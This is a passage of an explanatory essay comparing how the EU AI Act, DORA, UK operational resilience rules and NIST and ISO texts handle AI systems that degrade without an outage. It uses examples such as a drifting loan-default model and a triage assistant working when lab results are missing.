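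Shelby argues that these rules and the AI Act each leave out part of the problem. The AI Act mainly covers whether a system is accurate, fair and properly supervised. Resilience rules concern whether a service continues when a system fails, but firms usually recognise failure by an outage. The loan model described earlier never had an outage, so it breached no limit on downtime.

Suppose the model predicts that 4% of the bank's new customers will default, but 7% do. A limit of two percentage points on the gap between predicted and actual default rates would catch this. Shelby recommends switching to a fallback when a model exceeds such a limit. The bank would also need to monitor applicants' details, because it may take months to learn who has defaulted.

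The gap is narrower than it first appears. Shelby acknowledges that an impact tolerance can limit the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, so a firm could already set a limit on wrong decisions. British banks also have separate rules on model risk, and the AI Act will require credit-scoring systems to perform consistently, so someone may notice the drift. But Shelby points out that the team responsible for models and the team that keeps services running rarely share a list of the systems they depend on. If the second team has no limit on wrong decisions, the firm might never switch to the fallback.

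A fallback may exist only in documentation. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces a set of fixed rules for monitoring payments with a learned model and then scraps the rules. In another, an AI assistant handles customers' questions, with a staffed call centre as the fallback. If the firm cuts the call centre's staff because the assistant works well, it gradually loses its fallback without changing the assistant. Shelby recommends rehearsing fallbacks regularly, which would let the firm discover the loss before its customers did.

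A firm may also rely on one outside model for several services. Each service can look replaceable when the firm assesses it alone, but a fault in the model would affect all of them at once, as the blackout affected Waymo's fleet. The firm may not know when the supplier changes the model. This makes Shelby's limits on wrong answers more useful but harder to monitor.

### Who has to name a minimum level

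The table compares what the texts require.

| Text | Who must comply | Essential capabilities | Minimum levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Not specified | Left to human judgement |
| ISO/IEC draft on systems resilience | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | Each project identifies its "required capability" | Suggested for recovery plans |
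| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Not specified | "Appropriate", with no figure |
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Firms identify critical functions | Firms set recovery times |
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks and some other financial firms | Firms identify important services | Firms set impact tolerances |

None of these standards or laws requires an AI developer to name the system's essential capabilities and set a minimum level for each when inputs are degraded. The UK rules come closest, but they apply to the bank that uses a model, not to the company that built it. They also protect a service such as lending, which is broader than a single model capability.

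Other parts of the AI Act partly fill the gap. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness buyers can expect. Under these duties, a careful provider could set a minimum for how well a triage system flags danger when blood results are missing, but another might set a single threshold for overall accuracy and test it mostly on complete records. An authority could reject that approach as unsuitable for triage, but the law sets no figure it could cite.

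Legislators can be more specific when a law covers one kind of product. The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles name an essential capability, reaching a safe stop, and specify when the vehicle must use it. A law that covers both hiring software and patient triage cannot name one function that matters most in every system, which supports the case for standards in each field. A standard for triage assistants could define danger flags as an essential capability, list the faults to test and set a minimum level of performance, though agreeing on these details would take time.

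For now, the hospital can put its own requirement into the contract, as the ISO/IEC draft suggests. It could refuse to accept the assistant until a test shows that the assistant meets the hospital's minimum for danger flags during a laboratory failure. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small clinic buying a standard product may have to accept the supplier's terms.
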